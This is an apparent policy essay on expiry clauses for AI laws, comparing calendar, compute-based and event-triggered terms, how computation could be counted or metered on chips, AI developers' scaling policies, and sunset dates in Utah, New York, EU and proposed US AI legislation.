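An AI system might need nine units of computation to design a possible new drug in 2027. Better algorithms might cut this to three units in 2028 and one in 2029. With the same chips running for the same hours, the system would design nine times as many drugs in 2029 as in 2027 while performing the same number of operations each year.

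The threefold yearly gain in this example is MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for training. If the amount of computation also grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and a law set to last for 20 years' worth of effective compute at the starting rate would expire after 1.8 years. A law that counted raw operations would expire after 3.2 years. By then AI systems would have done about 330 years' worth of work at the starting rate, counting the gains from better algorithms.

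The gap between the number of operations and AI abilities would be largest in an intelligence explosion driven by software. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new chips. AI abilities might then rise enormously while the number of operations grew no faster than before. A term based on raw FLOP would therefore work worst in one of the main situations MacAskill designed it for.

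Effective compute would fix this if anyone could measure it reliably. Stewart (2026), in an October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, describes a finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. But the rate depends on the level chosen, and Epoch AI gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. A company that wanted a law to expire soon would argue for a level near the top of that range, and the law's supporters would prefer one near the bottom.

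Drafters could avoid this dispute by writing an assumed rate of improvement into the law. An operation might count three times in the second year, nine times in the third, and so on. The multiplier would certainly be somewhat wrong, but everyone could calculate the same total, and legislators could correct the multiplier at each renewal. Even if the number of operations per year stayed the same, a law given 20 years' worth of operations at the first year's rate would end after about 3.3 years. Such a rule is partly a calendar term, because the weights rise with the date whether or not algorithms improve.

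### People do not think faster when chips do

The most serious objection to compute terms is that they require decisions faster than people can make good ones. If an AI licensing agency had a 3.2-year term, a review on the Texas timetable would have to begin less than two years after the agency opened, when there would be little record to examine.

Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that if the American government had had only 24 hours to decide, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks" (quoted in MacAskill and Moorhouse). Legislators who face an expiring AI law every few months might likewise make bad decisions, or renew everything without reading it.

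One reply is that AI could speed up the review by analysing accident reports or drafting amendments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but they think people would still limit how fast the review could go. Supporters of compute terms can also point out that a calendar term doesn't give legislators any more time, and just lets them leave an outdated law in place while the world changes. A hurried review is probably better than none when a law's main danger is that it becomes obsolete, but if the law prevents a catastrophe, a lapse caused by haste could be much worse than a few years of outdated rules.

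### Companies that could move the date

In late 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Some of them would be subject to the law and could try to change its expiry date by changing how much they compute.

Delaying the law's expiry would be expensive. In the 3.2-year example, if all five companies halved their computing for the last six months, they would lose half their AI output for that period, and the law would last about seven weeks longer. Bringing the date forward would be easier, because a company can run pointless calculations on idle chips for little more than the cost of the electricity. If the five had enough spare capacity to raise their computing by a fifth for six months, the law would end about three weeks early.

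Shifting a law's expiry by a few weeks would usually not matter, but it would matter a great deal if an election or a change of majority fell within those weeks, as might happen with Section 702. The companies could also shift the date more cheaply by misreporting how much computation they use.

### A date that nobody knows in advance

When a law's term is measured in computation, people have to forecast the date of the renewal vote, which a calendar term would fix in advance. If the computation used each year could grow anywhere from twofold to fourfold annually, a law given 20 years' worth at the initial rate could last from 2.4 to 3.9 years. A company deciding whether to build a testing centre would not know how long it had to earn back the cost, and the law might expire during the legislature's summer recess.

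The forecast would improve as the total approached the limit, especially if someone published the total every month. A grace period after the limit would weaken the clause more than its length suggests. By the end of the 3.2-year term, computers would be working at 19 times their original rate, so a further year would add about 32 years' worth of computation at the original rate, more than the entire term had used. To give a year's notice without exceeding the limit, officials would have to announce the expiry when computers had used only a little over a third of the allowance, and they would have to predict the growth rate correctly.

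### When AI slows down

A compute term would last longer if AI development slowed or stopped. If computation grew 2.5-fold in the first year and then levelled off, the law would last a little over eight years, instead of 3.2 years if growth continued at that rate. If a treaty cut AI computation to a tenth of its starting level on the day the law passed, 20 years' worth of computation would take 200 years to use.

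If computation were used slowly enough, a law whose term is measured in computation could last 200 years. Wars, elections and recessions would continue as before, and Jefferson's complaint about laws that remain in force after their makers die would apply in full. The usual reply is that less would change during that time, so there would be less need to reconsider the law, but this is reasonable only if AI is the only source of change.

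A compute term is especially unsuitable for a law that restricts computation, because the better the law worked, the longer it would last. In the Forethought essay where he proposes reauthorisation clauses, MacAskill also suggests international agreements to limit how many chips or power stations are built each year. Such an agreement would postpone the expiry of every law with a compute term, including laws unrelated to the agreement.

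### Ending a law when something happens

An event trigger, such as AI reaching a certain ability, doesn't require counting operations. It would also reflect progress in algorithms, but someone has to decide whether the event has happened.

MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a January 2026 Forethought note, defines a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the threshold had been reached, guided by tests of AI ability, figures for investment in AI and economic indicators.

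The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel declared that AI had crossed the threshold. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on matters such as new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings and protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own work and did not try to steal AI models. MacAskill expects that the United States would still make the final decisions.

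He wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before one country is far more powerful than the rest, so that other countries' threats still carry weight. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see what is approaching and use good AI systems to help them think. These aims may conflict, because an AI that can help draft a dozen treaties may already be able to give its owner a large lead.

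Drafters could use the same threshold to start the convention's negotiations and to trigger a law's expiry under a reauthorisation clause. For example, an AI licensing law might expire a year after the panel's declaration, so that legislators would have to rewrite it in light of what the convention had agreed.

MacAskill argues that a threshold marks a clear moment in a gradual process, which makes it easier for politicians to act and gives researchers a reason to prepare. A compute term has some of this advantage, because people can see from a published total that a deadline is approaching. The convention also includes a pause, so delegates would not have to negotiate while AI abilities were improving. A compute term only sets a deadline, so AI development continues during the debate.

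One month is still very short. The talks on Intelsat's definitive agreements took 27 months and dealt only with satellites. MacAskill replies that experts could do most of the drafting beforehand, as they often do for a new country's constitution, and that delegates could extend the convention. He also concedes that his plan helps mainly if the explosion unfolds over several months or a few years. If it took days or weeks, it might be well under way before the delegates met, and if it took much longer, governments could probably manage it through ordinary politics.

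A commenter on the note at the EA Forum, a discussion site, raised two further problems. The explosion might never come, and governments waiting for it could neglect dangers that build up gradually. Or the panel might declare it too early because AI had passed some test. A law with only an event trigger could likewise last forever in the first case and end for no good reason in the second. The commenter added that some countries might make larger concessions because they did not expect to have to honour them. That could help a drafter get an event trigger adopted, but those countries would then have a strong motive to dispute the panel's decision.

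An event trigger also works only once. After the panel has announced the start of an intelligence explosion, the renewed law needs a different event or a different kind of term, whereas a compute count can restart at each renewal.

### Whichever comes first

Drafters can combine different kinds of term. MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project combines an event with a calendar limit. A domestic AI law could end after 20 calendar years or after 200 years' worth of world AI computation, whichever came first, but not before four years had passed.

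The larger allowance makes sense if AI does about a tenth of a society's research when the law passes, because 200 years' worth of AI's work then equals about 20 years' worth of all research. If computation grew 2.5-fold a year, the law would last 5.7 years. If it grew 4.6-fold a year, the law would reach the compute limit after 3.8 years, and the minimum term would extend it to four. If computation grew by only 20 per cent a year, the law would reach both the compute and calendar limits at almost the same time. If governments paused AI, the calendar limit would end the law after 20 years.

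With the smaller allowance of 20 years' worth, the law would expire at the four-year minimum whenever computation at least doubled each year. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, the law would in effect have an ordinary four-year term, so drafters could leave the computation out.

The four-year minimum period gives legislators time to deliberate, but it partly defeats the purpose of the compute term, which is to make laws expire sooner when technology changes faster. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, four years would contain 40 years' worth of change. A legislature could have the compute limit trigger a review and a guaranteed vote during the minimum period, while keeping the law in force until the four years were over. Legislators could then change an outdated law early, and if they failed to agree, they would have time to try again before it expired.

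## Who would count the computation, and how

If a law expired once the world's computers had done a set amount of computation, someone would have to work out when that happened, whereas anyone can check a calendar date. Companies could escape legal duties or lose legal protections on that day, so their lawyers would examine the calculation closely. Laws already depend on official statistics. American Social Security payments, for example, rise with a consumer price index compiled by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which does not pay the benefits. A law that expires by computation would need a similar published statistic from a body with no stake in the result.

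A national statistics office seems the best choice to count the computation. It can usually require companies to answer its surveys, and it can keep their answers confidential while publishing the total. The imagined AI licensing agency should not do the counting, because it would have to close if the total reached the limit and nobody renewed the law, so it would have a reason to count low. Companies that dislike the law would have a reason to count high. Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates, but it is a research group that cannot compel companies to supply data and is free to change its methods.

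The drafters would also need a rule about corrections, since statistics offices often revise their figures. If the office announced in March that the total had reached the limit, then lowered its estimate below the limit in June, the law would have ended too early. A court might then have to decide whether a company that released an unlicensed AI system in April had broken the law. The drafters could prevent such disputes by making the certified figure final and letting people challenge a draft before the office certifies it.

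### Defining an operation and keeping the method fixed

The office would first have to define an operation. An H100 chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a company could roughly double its count by switching to less precise numbers. AI chips can also do arithmetic on whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the two kinds of arithmetic as separate things to meter. A law that counted only floating-point operations would miss any AI work that developers moved to whole numbers.

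In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that a standards organisation define how to count the FLOP used to train and run AI models. He wants the count in order to cap AI development, but the same standard would work for a law that expires after a set amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also considers measures of memory and networking speed but concludes that they are too complex and variable to work as a clear trigger, which is a good reason to keep the legal count simple.

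An office can miscount the total computation and still end the law on the right day if its count is always off by the same factor. Suppose the law expires after 20 years' worth of computation at the rate the office measures when the law begins. If the office assumes that every chip runs at full speed, but the real average is a third of that, it triples both the starting rate and every later figure, so the errors cancel. They would not cancel if the statute set a fixed number of operations.

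The law will expire on the wrong date if the size of the error in the count changes during its term. Suppose capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, and soon after the law began chips went from running at a third of full speed to half. If the count missed that change, the law would expire as much as five months late. Changing the method can also change the error, so the office should wait until the next renewal to adopt a better one.

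### Chip sales, electricity and company records

An estimate based on chip sales doesn't require cooperation from the companies that run data centres. Epoch AI's estimates of total capacity start from sales. But sales figures give little information about how heavily the chips are used. They are also more reliable for a world total than for a national one, because a smuggled chip still counts as a sale but may be running in an unexpected country.

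Electricity use is a closer measure of the computation done, since idle chips draw less power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use, and considers power monitoring ready for rough estimates. Data centres already meter their electricity. The main difficulty is that a site running climate simulations can look much like one training an AI model, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based methods confuse the two.

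Chips also do more computation per unit of electricity as they improve, and the office would have to correct for this. Suppose electricity use grows 1.8-fold a year and computation per unit of electricity grows 1.4-fold, so total computation grows about 2.5-fold. If the office ignored the gain in efficiency, a law that should last 3.2 years would last about 4.3.

Data center operators' records would give the most detailed count available now. Cloud companies already log which chips each customer used and for how long, because they bill for that use. Billing records leave out chips that companies run in their own buildings, but a statute could require every large operator to report. The duty should fall on whoever runs the building, because otherwise a cloud company and its customer might both report the same work. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a few reports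 would cover most of the total.

These companies would also have an interest in the result. Ansari finds that the compute rules of the European Union and the United States, and the voluntary British system, have all relied on companies' own reports, with no independent technical check. A statistics office could check some of these reports against other records. If a company reported that a million chips had run without a break, sales records should show that it had a million chips, and its electricity bills should be high enough to match. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to a tax audit. Such checks would catch invented computation, but not pointless calculations, which use real chips and power.

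Aguirre would introduce reporting in stages, starting with well-documented quarterly estimates and ending with totals backed by cryptographic proof. The requirement would cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, a speed that about 500 H100s could reach at their 8-bit peak. A law that expired after a set amount of computation, as measured by these reports, would not count the computation used by smaller models. This would matter little if their share of all computation stayed the same, but the law would expire late if developers moved work from large models to small ones.

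A national office could not compel companies abroad to report the computation they use. If the law counted computation worldwide, the office would probably have to combine reports from domestic operators with estimates for other countries based on chip sales.

### Meters on the chips

A meter on each chip could in principle measure computation directly. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory use and power. But its makers designed them to find faults, and an owner might be able to alter the software that their readings pass through. According to an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop a purpose-built, tamper-resistant meter, and chips containing it would take another four years to become widespread.

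That totals five and a half to eight years, much longer than a 3.2-year term, so the first laws of this kind would have to rely on other sources.

| Source | What it measures | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The capacity that buyers own | Idle, broken and uninstalled chips | Epoch AI already publishes estimates |
| Electricity use | The energy a site consumes | What the chips were doing, and gains in efficiency | Ready for rough estimates |
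| Operators' records | How long each type of chip ran | Operators abroad, small operators and false reports | Cloud companies already keep them |
| Meters on chips | The work each chip performs | Older chips without a meter | Five and a half to eight years for purpose-built meters |

The office would need only the total, so it could meter a sample of chips instead of every one. Even if chips differed widely in how busy they were, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average for 10,000 chips chosen at random would usually fall within about 0.6 points of the average for all chips. Chips in one building often work on the same job, so the office would have to spread its sample over many sites. Even so, sampling could correct the biggest weakness of the sales estimates fairly cheaply.

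A statute could also count all computing done on a listed set of chips, so that nobody would have to separate AI from other work. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software told AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against companies trying to disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so the list could be short. A count limited to those chips would miss AI that runs on phones and home computers.

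### How a metered chip licence works

Most research on chip meters has a more ambitious aim than statistics, which is to let a regulator decide who may use a chip at all. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version meant to make stolen or smuggled chips useless. Existing chips could receive it as an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The process has six steps:

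1. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the chip's number, a number for the licence and an allowance of work. It signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
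4. The chip records the licence as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. As the chip works, the meter counts down.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until its owner supplies one.

The identity number stops an owner from using a licence on multiple chips, and the rising licence numbers stop the owner from reusing it on the same chip.

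Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track hours of use. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use in about a week. An H100 could perform roughly 10²¹ 8-bit operations in that time. But the clock also ticks while the chip waits for data, so a total based on cycles would overstate the computation done.

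O'Gara and colleagues list other things a licence could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations and the amount of data moving to memory or between chips. Using several meters at once would make tampering harder, since their readings should agree. Researchers have yet to settle which quantities to meter and how large each allowance should be. A small allowance gives the regulator closer control, but the owner has to renew it more often, and in a large data centre that may mean renewals for hundreds of thousands of chips.

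Part of the idea is already in commercial use. Intel sells server processors with some functions locked, and its On Demand service unlocks them for customers who buy a licence. However, a customer who wants an extra feature is much less of a threat to the lock than a government determined to break it.

In 2024 Petrie thought a robust version of the firmware might take about six months to develop. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes. The two judgements partly concern different things, because Petrie accepted that an attacker with physical access might defeat the firmware version.

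A later design (Petrie 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*) would build the licence check into the chip. Thousands of small circuits, each with its own allowance, would control essential parts of the chip's work. Each circuit would produce a new random number for the regulator to sign, so an old licence could not be reused. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area.

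How much protection a meter needs depends on who wants to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish users who would spend little on cheating and fear being caught from those who would spend heavily and not care if they were caught. Ansari thinks no device can be made tamper-proof, so the goal should be hardware on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections. For a domestic compute term, seals and occasional inspections would probably be enough, because a company that cheated could usually shift the expiry date by only a few weeks. Rival governments that relied on meters to enforce a treaty would need much stronger protection.

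### When the chips need a licence and the law has expired

A metered chip licence renews one owner's permission to use a chip, while a reauthorisation clause renews a law. A regulator might renew millions of chip licences every week without a vote by legislators, and a legislature could renew an AI law in a country that has no chip licences. A law that expires after a set amount of computation needs only an aggregate count, so its meters would not need the ability to switch anything off.

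Combining the two would create a new problem when the law expires. Suppose the AI licensing agency of 2027 also signs chip licences, each good for about a week, and the legislature fails to renew the agency. No law would require a chip licence any more, but the chips still wouldn't run without one. Within about a week they would all stop, unless owners had stored spare licences. This resembles the earlier case in which a ban outlasts the agency that grants exemptions from it, except that here the hardware would enforce the ban.

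Manufacturers could release an update that removed the check from the firmware version, but not from Petrie's later design, because its public key is part of the circuit. A very large final licence would help only until the chip next lost power, which resets that design's allowance to zero. The law could order the agency to publish its private key before closing, so that owners could sign their own licences. But the agency could then never control those chips again, even if the legislature revived the law a month later. It would be safer for the law to name another body to keep signing licences during a lapse.

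Petrie thinks chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because they have conflicting interests, such as avoiding the bad publicity of refusing a customer. They could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved. Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to protect against a stolen key. But if the signers were treaty members, a government that refused to sign could halt the other members' chips, which would give it far more power than a veto over the treaty's renewal.

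### Company policies that once used compute as a trigger

No legislature appears to have passed a law that expires after a set amount of computation has been used. The closest working precedent is in AI developers' safety policies, which once required new tests for dangerous abilities after a set increase in effective compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. The company aimed for tests that would give a warning while the dangerous level was still six times the model's effective compute. Effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next test, so the dangerous level should still be at least 1.5 times the model's effective compute at that point.

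OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training after a model's main training.

The table converts these multiples into time, assuming that effective training compute grows 15-fold a year. That rate is Epoch AI's figure for yearly growth in training compute (fivefold) multiplied by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for yearly gains from better algorithms (threefold).

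| Developer | Increase that called for new tests | Time at 15-fold growth | Later approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 6 months | A report every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analysis of much more capable models |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 8 months | Assessments triggered by levels of ability |
| OpenAI | More than 2-fold | 3 months | Tests of new frontier models and major advances in ability |

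On this trend, Anthropic's three-month rule would usually have required a test before the fourfold rule did. But compute can jump from one model to the next, and the compute trigger was most useful as protection against such jumps. Suppose a company trained a new model over 100 days with 16 times the compute of the last model it had tested, using the same algorithms. The fourfold rule would require a test after 25 days and another at the end, while a three-month rule might not require any until about day 90.

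The rule proved hard to apply. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It also said that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not predict such margins with confidence using its methods. In response, it extended the three-month interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed tests.

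Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger, but described measuring effective compute as an open research question. Anthropic had complete records of its own training but no metric for improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods, so it counted them in calendar time. A statistics office would have even more difficulty, because it would have to measure effective compute for every developer.

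Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses a calendar interval and an event trigger for its reports, in place of the earlier compute multiple. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

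The other two developers also moved towards judging ability directly. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets out levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, new, lower levels trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

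These changes are evidence against using compute to measure what a particular model can do. They are weaker evidence against a compute term, which could use a rougher measure because it would only set when legislators vote. Anthropic's stated reason for the 2026 rewrite was also mostly about competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

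The newer triggers also give companies more discretion. Anthropic decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new reports still largely rely on self-reporting. That discretion would be unacceptable in a law whose expiry would free the company from its duties.

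## Expiry dates in AI law and AI bills

Legislators have put end dates on several AI rules, always in days, months or years rather than computation. Some of these dates end a safety regulation, which gives AI companies more freedom. Others end a waiver that temporarily exempts a company from a rule, or a federal ban on state AI laws, and companies lose freedom when either lapses.

The table gives the main examples as they stood in early December 2026.

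| Provision | What would end | What would follow | Term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | A state AI office and its power to grant waivers | No new waivers | Until 1 July 2027 | In force |
| Waivers under the Utah act | One company's exemption from a rule | The company must obey the rule again | 12 months, extendable to 36 | In force |
| New York's limits on replacing state workers with AI | The limits | State agencies may replace workers | Until July 2028 | In force |
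| The European Union's AI Act | The European Commission's power to update parts of the act | The act continues, but those parts need new legislation to change | Five years, renewed automatically | In its first term, to mid-2029 |
| The proposed US moratorium of 2025 | A ban on enforcing state AI laws | States may enforce them | Ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| The Great American AI Act | A ban on state laws about AI development | States may regulate development | Three years | Discussion draft |
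| The FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders against dangerous AI models | The developer may resume work | 45 or 90 days | Introduced, not enacted |
| The SANDBOX Act | Waivers from federal rules | The rules apply again | Two years, up to ten in total | Introduced, not enacted |

### Utah's temporary office and its waivers

Utah's AI act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire on 1 May 2025. It created an office that studies the risks and benefits of AI, consults companies about possible rules, and grants waivers. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), a bill with no other purpose, moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027.

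The original repeal date was badly chosen because it fell six days before 7 May 2025, when the bill would normally have taken effect. The bill could take effect sooner, on the governor's approval, only if two-thirds of the members elected to each house voted for it, so a bare majority in the 2025 session could not have extended the act without a gap. The July date avoids this problem because Utah's bills normally take effect in May.

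The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) changed the rules for waivers but not the act's end date, which Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists as 1 July 2027. Legislators have one more regular session, in early 2027, to renew the act.

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets a company ask the state's AI office to waive a law or rule that might hinder its use of AI. The company must show that consumers could benefit substantially and that it has an effective plan to monitor and reduce the risks. A waiver lasts up to 12 months. Since 2026, the office has been able to extend it twice, by 12 months each time; before then, it could extend it only once. The office must decide on an extension before the current period ends. It can cancel a waiver at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in the waiver.

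The office must report to a legislative committee before 30 November each year on its findings, the waivers it has granted and any legislation it recommends. The 2026 report is the last due before the act's end date, so Utah has something close to a sunset review, although the office is reporting on itself. The report may also contain less evidence than the original drafters intended, because the 2026 amendments deleted a duty to agree on benchmarks with participating companies and assess the results. The report must still cover outcomes.

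A waiver can outlast the act that authorizes it. If the office grants a 12-month waiver on 1 January 2027 and the act ends on 1 July, the waiver has six months left but the office that has to audit it no longer exists. The act contains no rule for this. A company could argue that its agreement still binds the state, and a consumer could reply that the exemption ended with the law that allowed it.

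### A condition of the governor's signature in New York

In December 2024 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, agreed to sign a law on state agencies' use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reports that a last-minute deal put a July 2028 end date on a policy restricting the state from replacing workers with AI. The deal also removed a requirement that agencies test systems for possible harm to civil liberties before using them.

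By using an expiry date, the law's supporters won the governor's signature and gave state workers protection they might not otherwise have had. But the protection ends in 2028, when workers may need it most, since AI will probably be able to do much more of their work by then than when Hochul signed the law. After the deadline, the state can replace workers unless legislators pass a new law and the governor signs it.

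### A power that renews itself in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has no overall end date, but its Article 97 limits how long the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change certain parts of the act through "delegated acts". These are rules the Commission writes under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The Commission can use them to change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation above which the act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

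The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on it by about the start of November 2028, nine months before the term ends. Parliament and the Council then have until about the start of May 2029 to object. If neither does, the power continues for another five years, and the same procedure applies at the end of each later term.

The power therefore renews if neither body acts. This has the same drawback as the British negative procedure, but the Commission cannot lose its power because of a crowded timetable. Either body can also revoke the power before the term ends.

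If the Commission's power to adjust the threshold lapsed, the companies' duties would remain, but any change to the threshold would have to go through the EU's full legislative process. An expiry date meant to keep officials under control could therefore leave an outdated rule in force for longer.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have no end date. Seven government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The word "interim" suggests that the regulators expect to replace the measures, but nothing obliges them to do so by a particular date. Intelsat's interim agreement, by contrast, gave its members a target date for new rules.

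### Temporary bans on state AI laws

American states have passed many AI laws while Congress has passed few, and some members of Congress want federal law to override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 a budget bill included a moratorium that would effectively have stopped states from enforcing any law regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium went through several versions before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

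Winter and Bullock (2026), both of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argue in *Radical Optionality* that the moratorium was a mistake. They point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely either to reverse it or to follow it with substantial rules of its own. They would accept Congress overriding a type of state law once it has decided on a federal policy for the same problem, even a policy of no regulation. They say Congress has always handled emerging technologies this way.

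The moratorium had an expiry date, but a very distant one by the standards of AI. If annual computation grew 2.5-fold each year, computers would perform about 650 times as many operations during a ten-year moratorium as during a three-year one.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. The override covered laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists some of the laws affected, including a Californian requirement for developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Californian, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced models.

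The draft would also have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and pay licensed outside auditors to check them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office. The summary gives an end date for the pre-emption but none for these federal duties.

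This combination would have put AI companies in a weak bargaining position when the ban on state laws came up for renewal. A state law that Congress has overridden usually stays on the books, so the California, New York and Illinois laws could have taken effect again after three years, while the federal duties continued. To avoid having to obey state and federal rules at once, the companies would have needed both chambers of Congress and the president to extend the ban. Anyone who wanted stricter federal rules could have demanded them in return. When an ordinary safety law has an expiry date, by contrast, the companies can wait for it to lapse.

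The expiry date did not satisfy the draft's opponents. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms while the technology moved fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it overrides. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reports opposition from industry and labour groups.

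Carson's objection has merit even against a three-year ban. The three years might include the period when state rules were most needed, and states would have little reason to keep the relevant staff or write new laws during the ban. But the ban would at least have ended without anyone having to assemble a majority to repeal it.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

In July the sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a plan for audits and transparency reports. It would override fewer state laws than the draft. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in three areas that the bill itself regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend, because federal rules would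 replace state rules on the same subjects. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) mentions no end date for the pre-emption, so it appears to be permanent, unlike the draft's broader temporary ban.

The new bill puts end dates on emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce found that an AI model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend work on it or restrict its use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the risk still existed. Keeping a model suspended for a year would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals.

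Short terms suit these orders better than they suit a statute, because one official can renew an order, so a deadlocked legislature cannot cause it to lapse by accident. The developer can also demand a quick hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order. But the developer, or a president who favoured the developer, could pressure the official every three months.

When the old export law lapsed, presidents kept its controls going under emergency powers. The bill would also limit this kind of substitution, by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still try to restrict the same model on other grounds.

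The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total, more than three times Utah's limit. With a short waiver, regulators can see what happens without a rule before deciding whether to keep it. After ten years, a company will have built its business around the exemption, and ending it will be much harder.

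### Frazier's case for expiry dates

Frazier worries that AI laws will outlive the problems they were meant to solve. His example is a US rule requiring truck drivers to put out warning triangles when they stop at the roadside. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so a company might have to pay someone to ride along in case it stops. When he wrote, regulators had not approved a proposal to allow warning lights on the truck instead, and some unions wanted to keep the rule.

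An expiry date would not have solved this by itself. If the triangle rule had lapsed, trucks with human drivers would no longer have needed triangles either. But the deadline would have made regulators write a new version and helped the driverless-truck companies in the bargaining over it. The unions could have used the same deadline to ask for something in return.

Frazier admits that expiry dates have often worked worse in practice than in theory. Legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review later. If the political mood then changes or the review leaves out something important, the temporary law can become permanent. A vague expiry clause also leaves companies unsure whether to adapt to a law that may soon expire.

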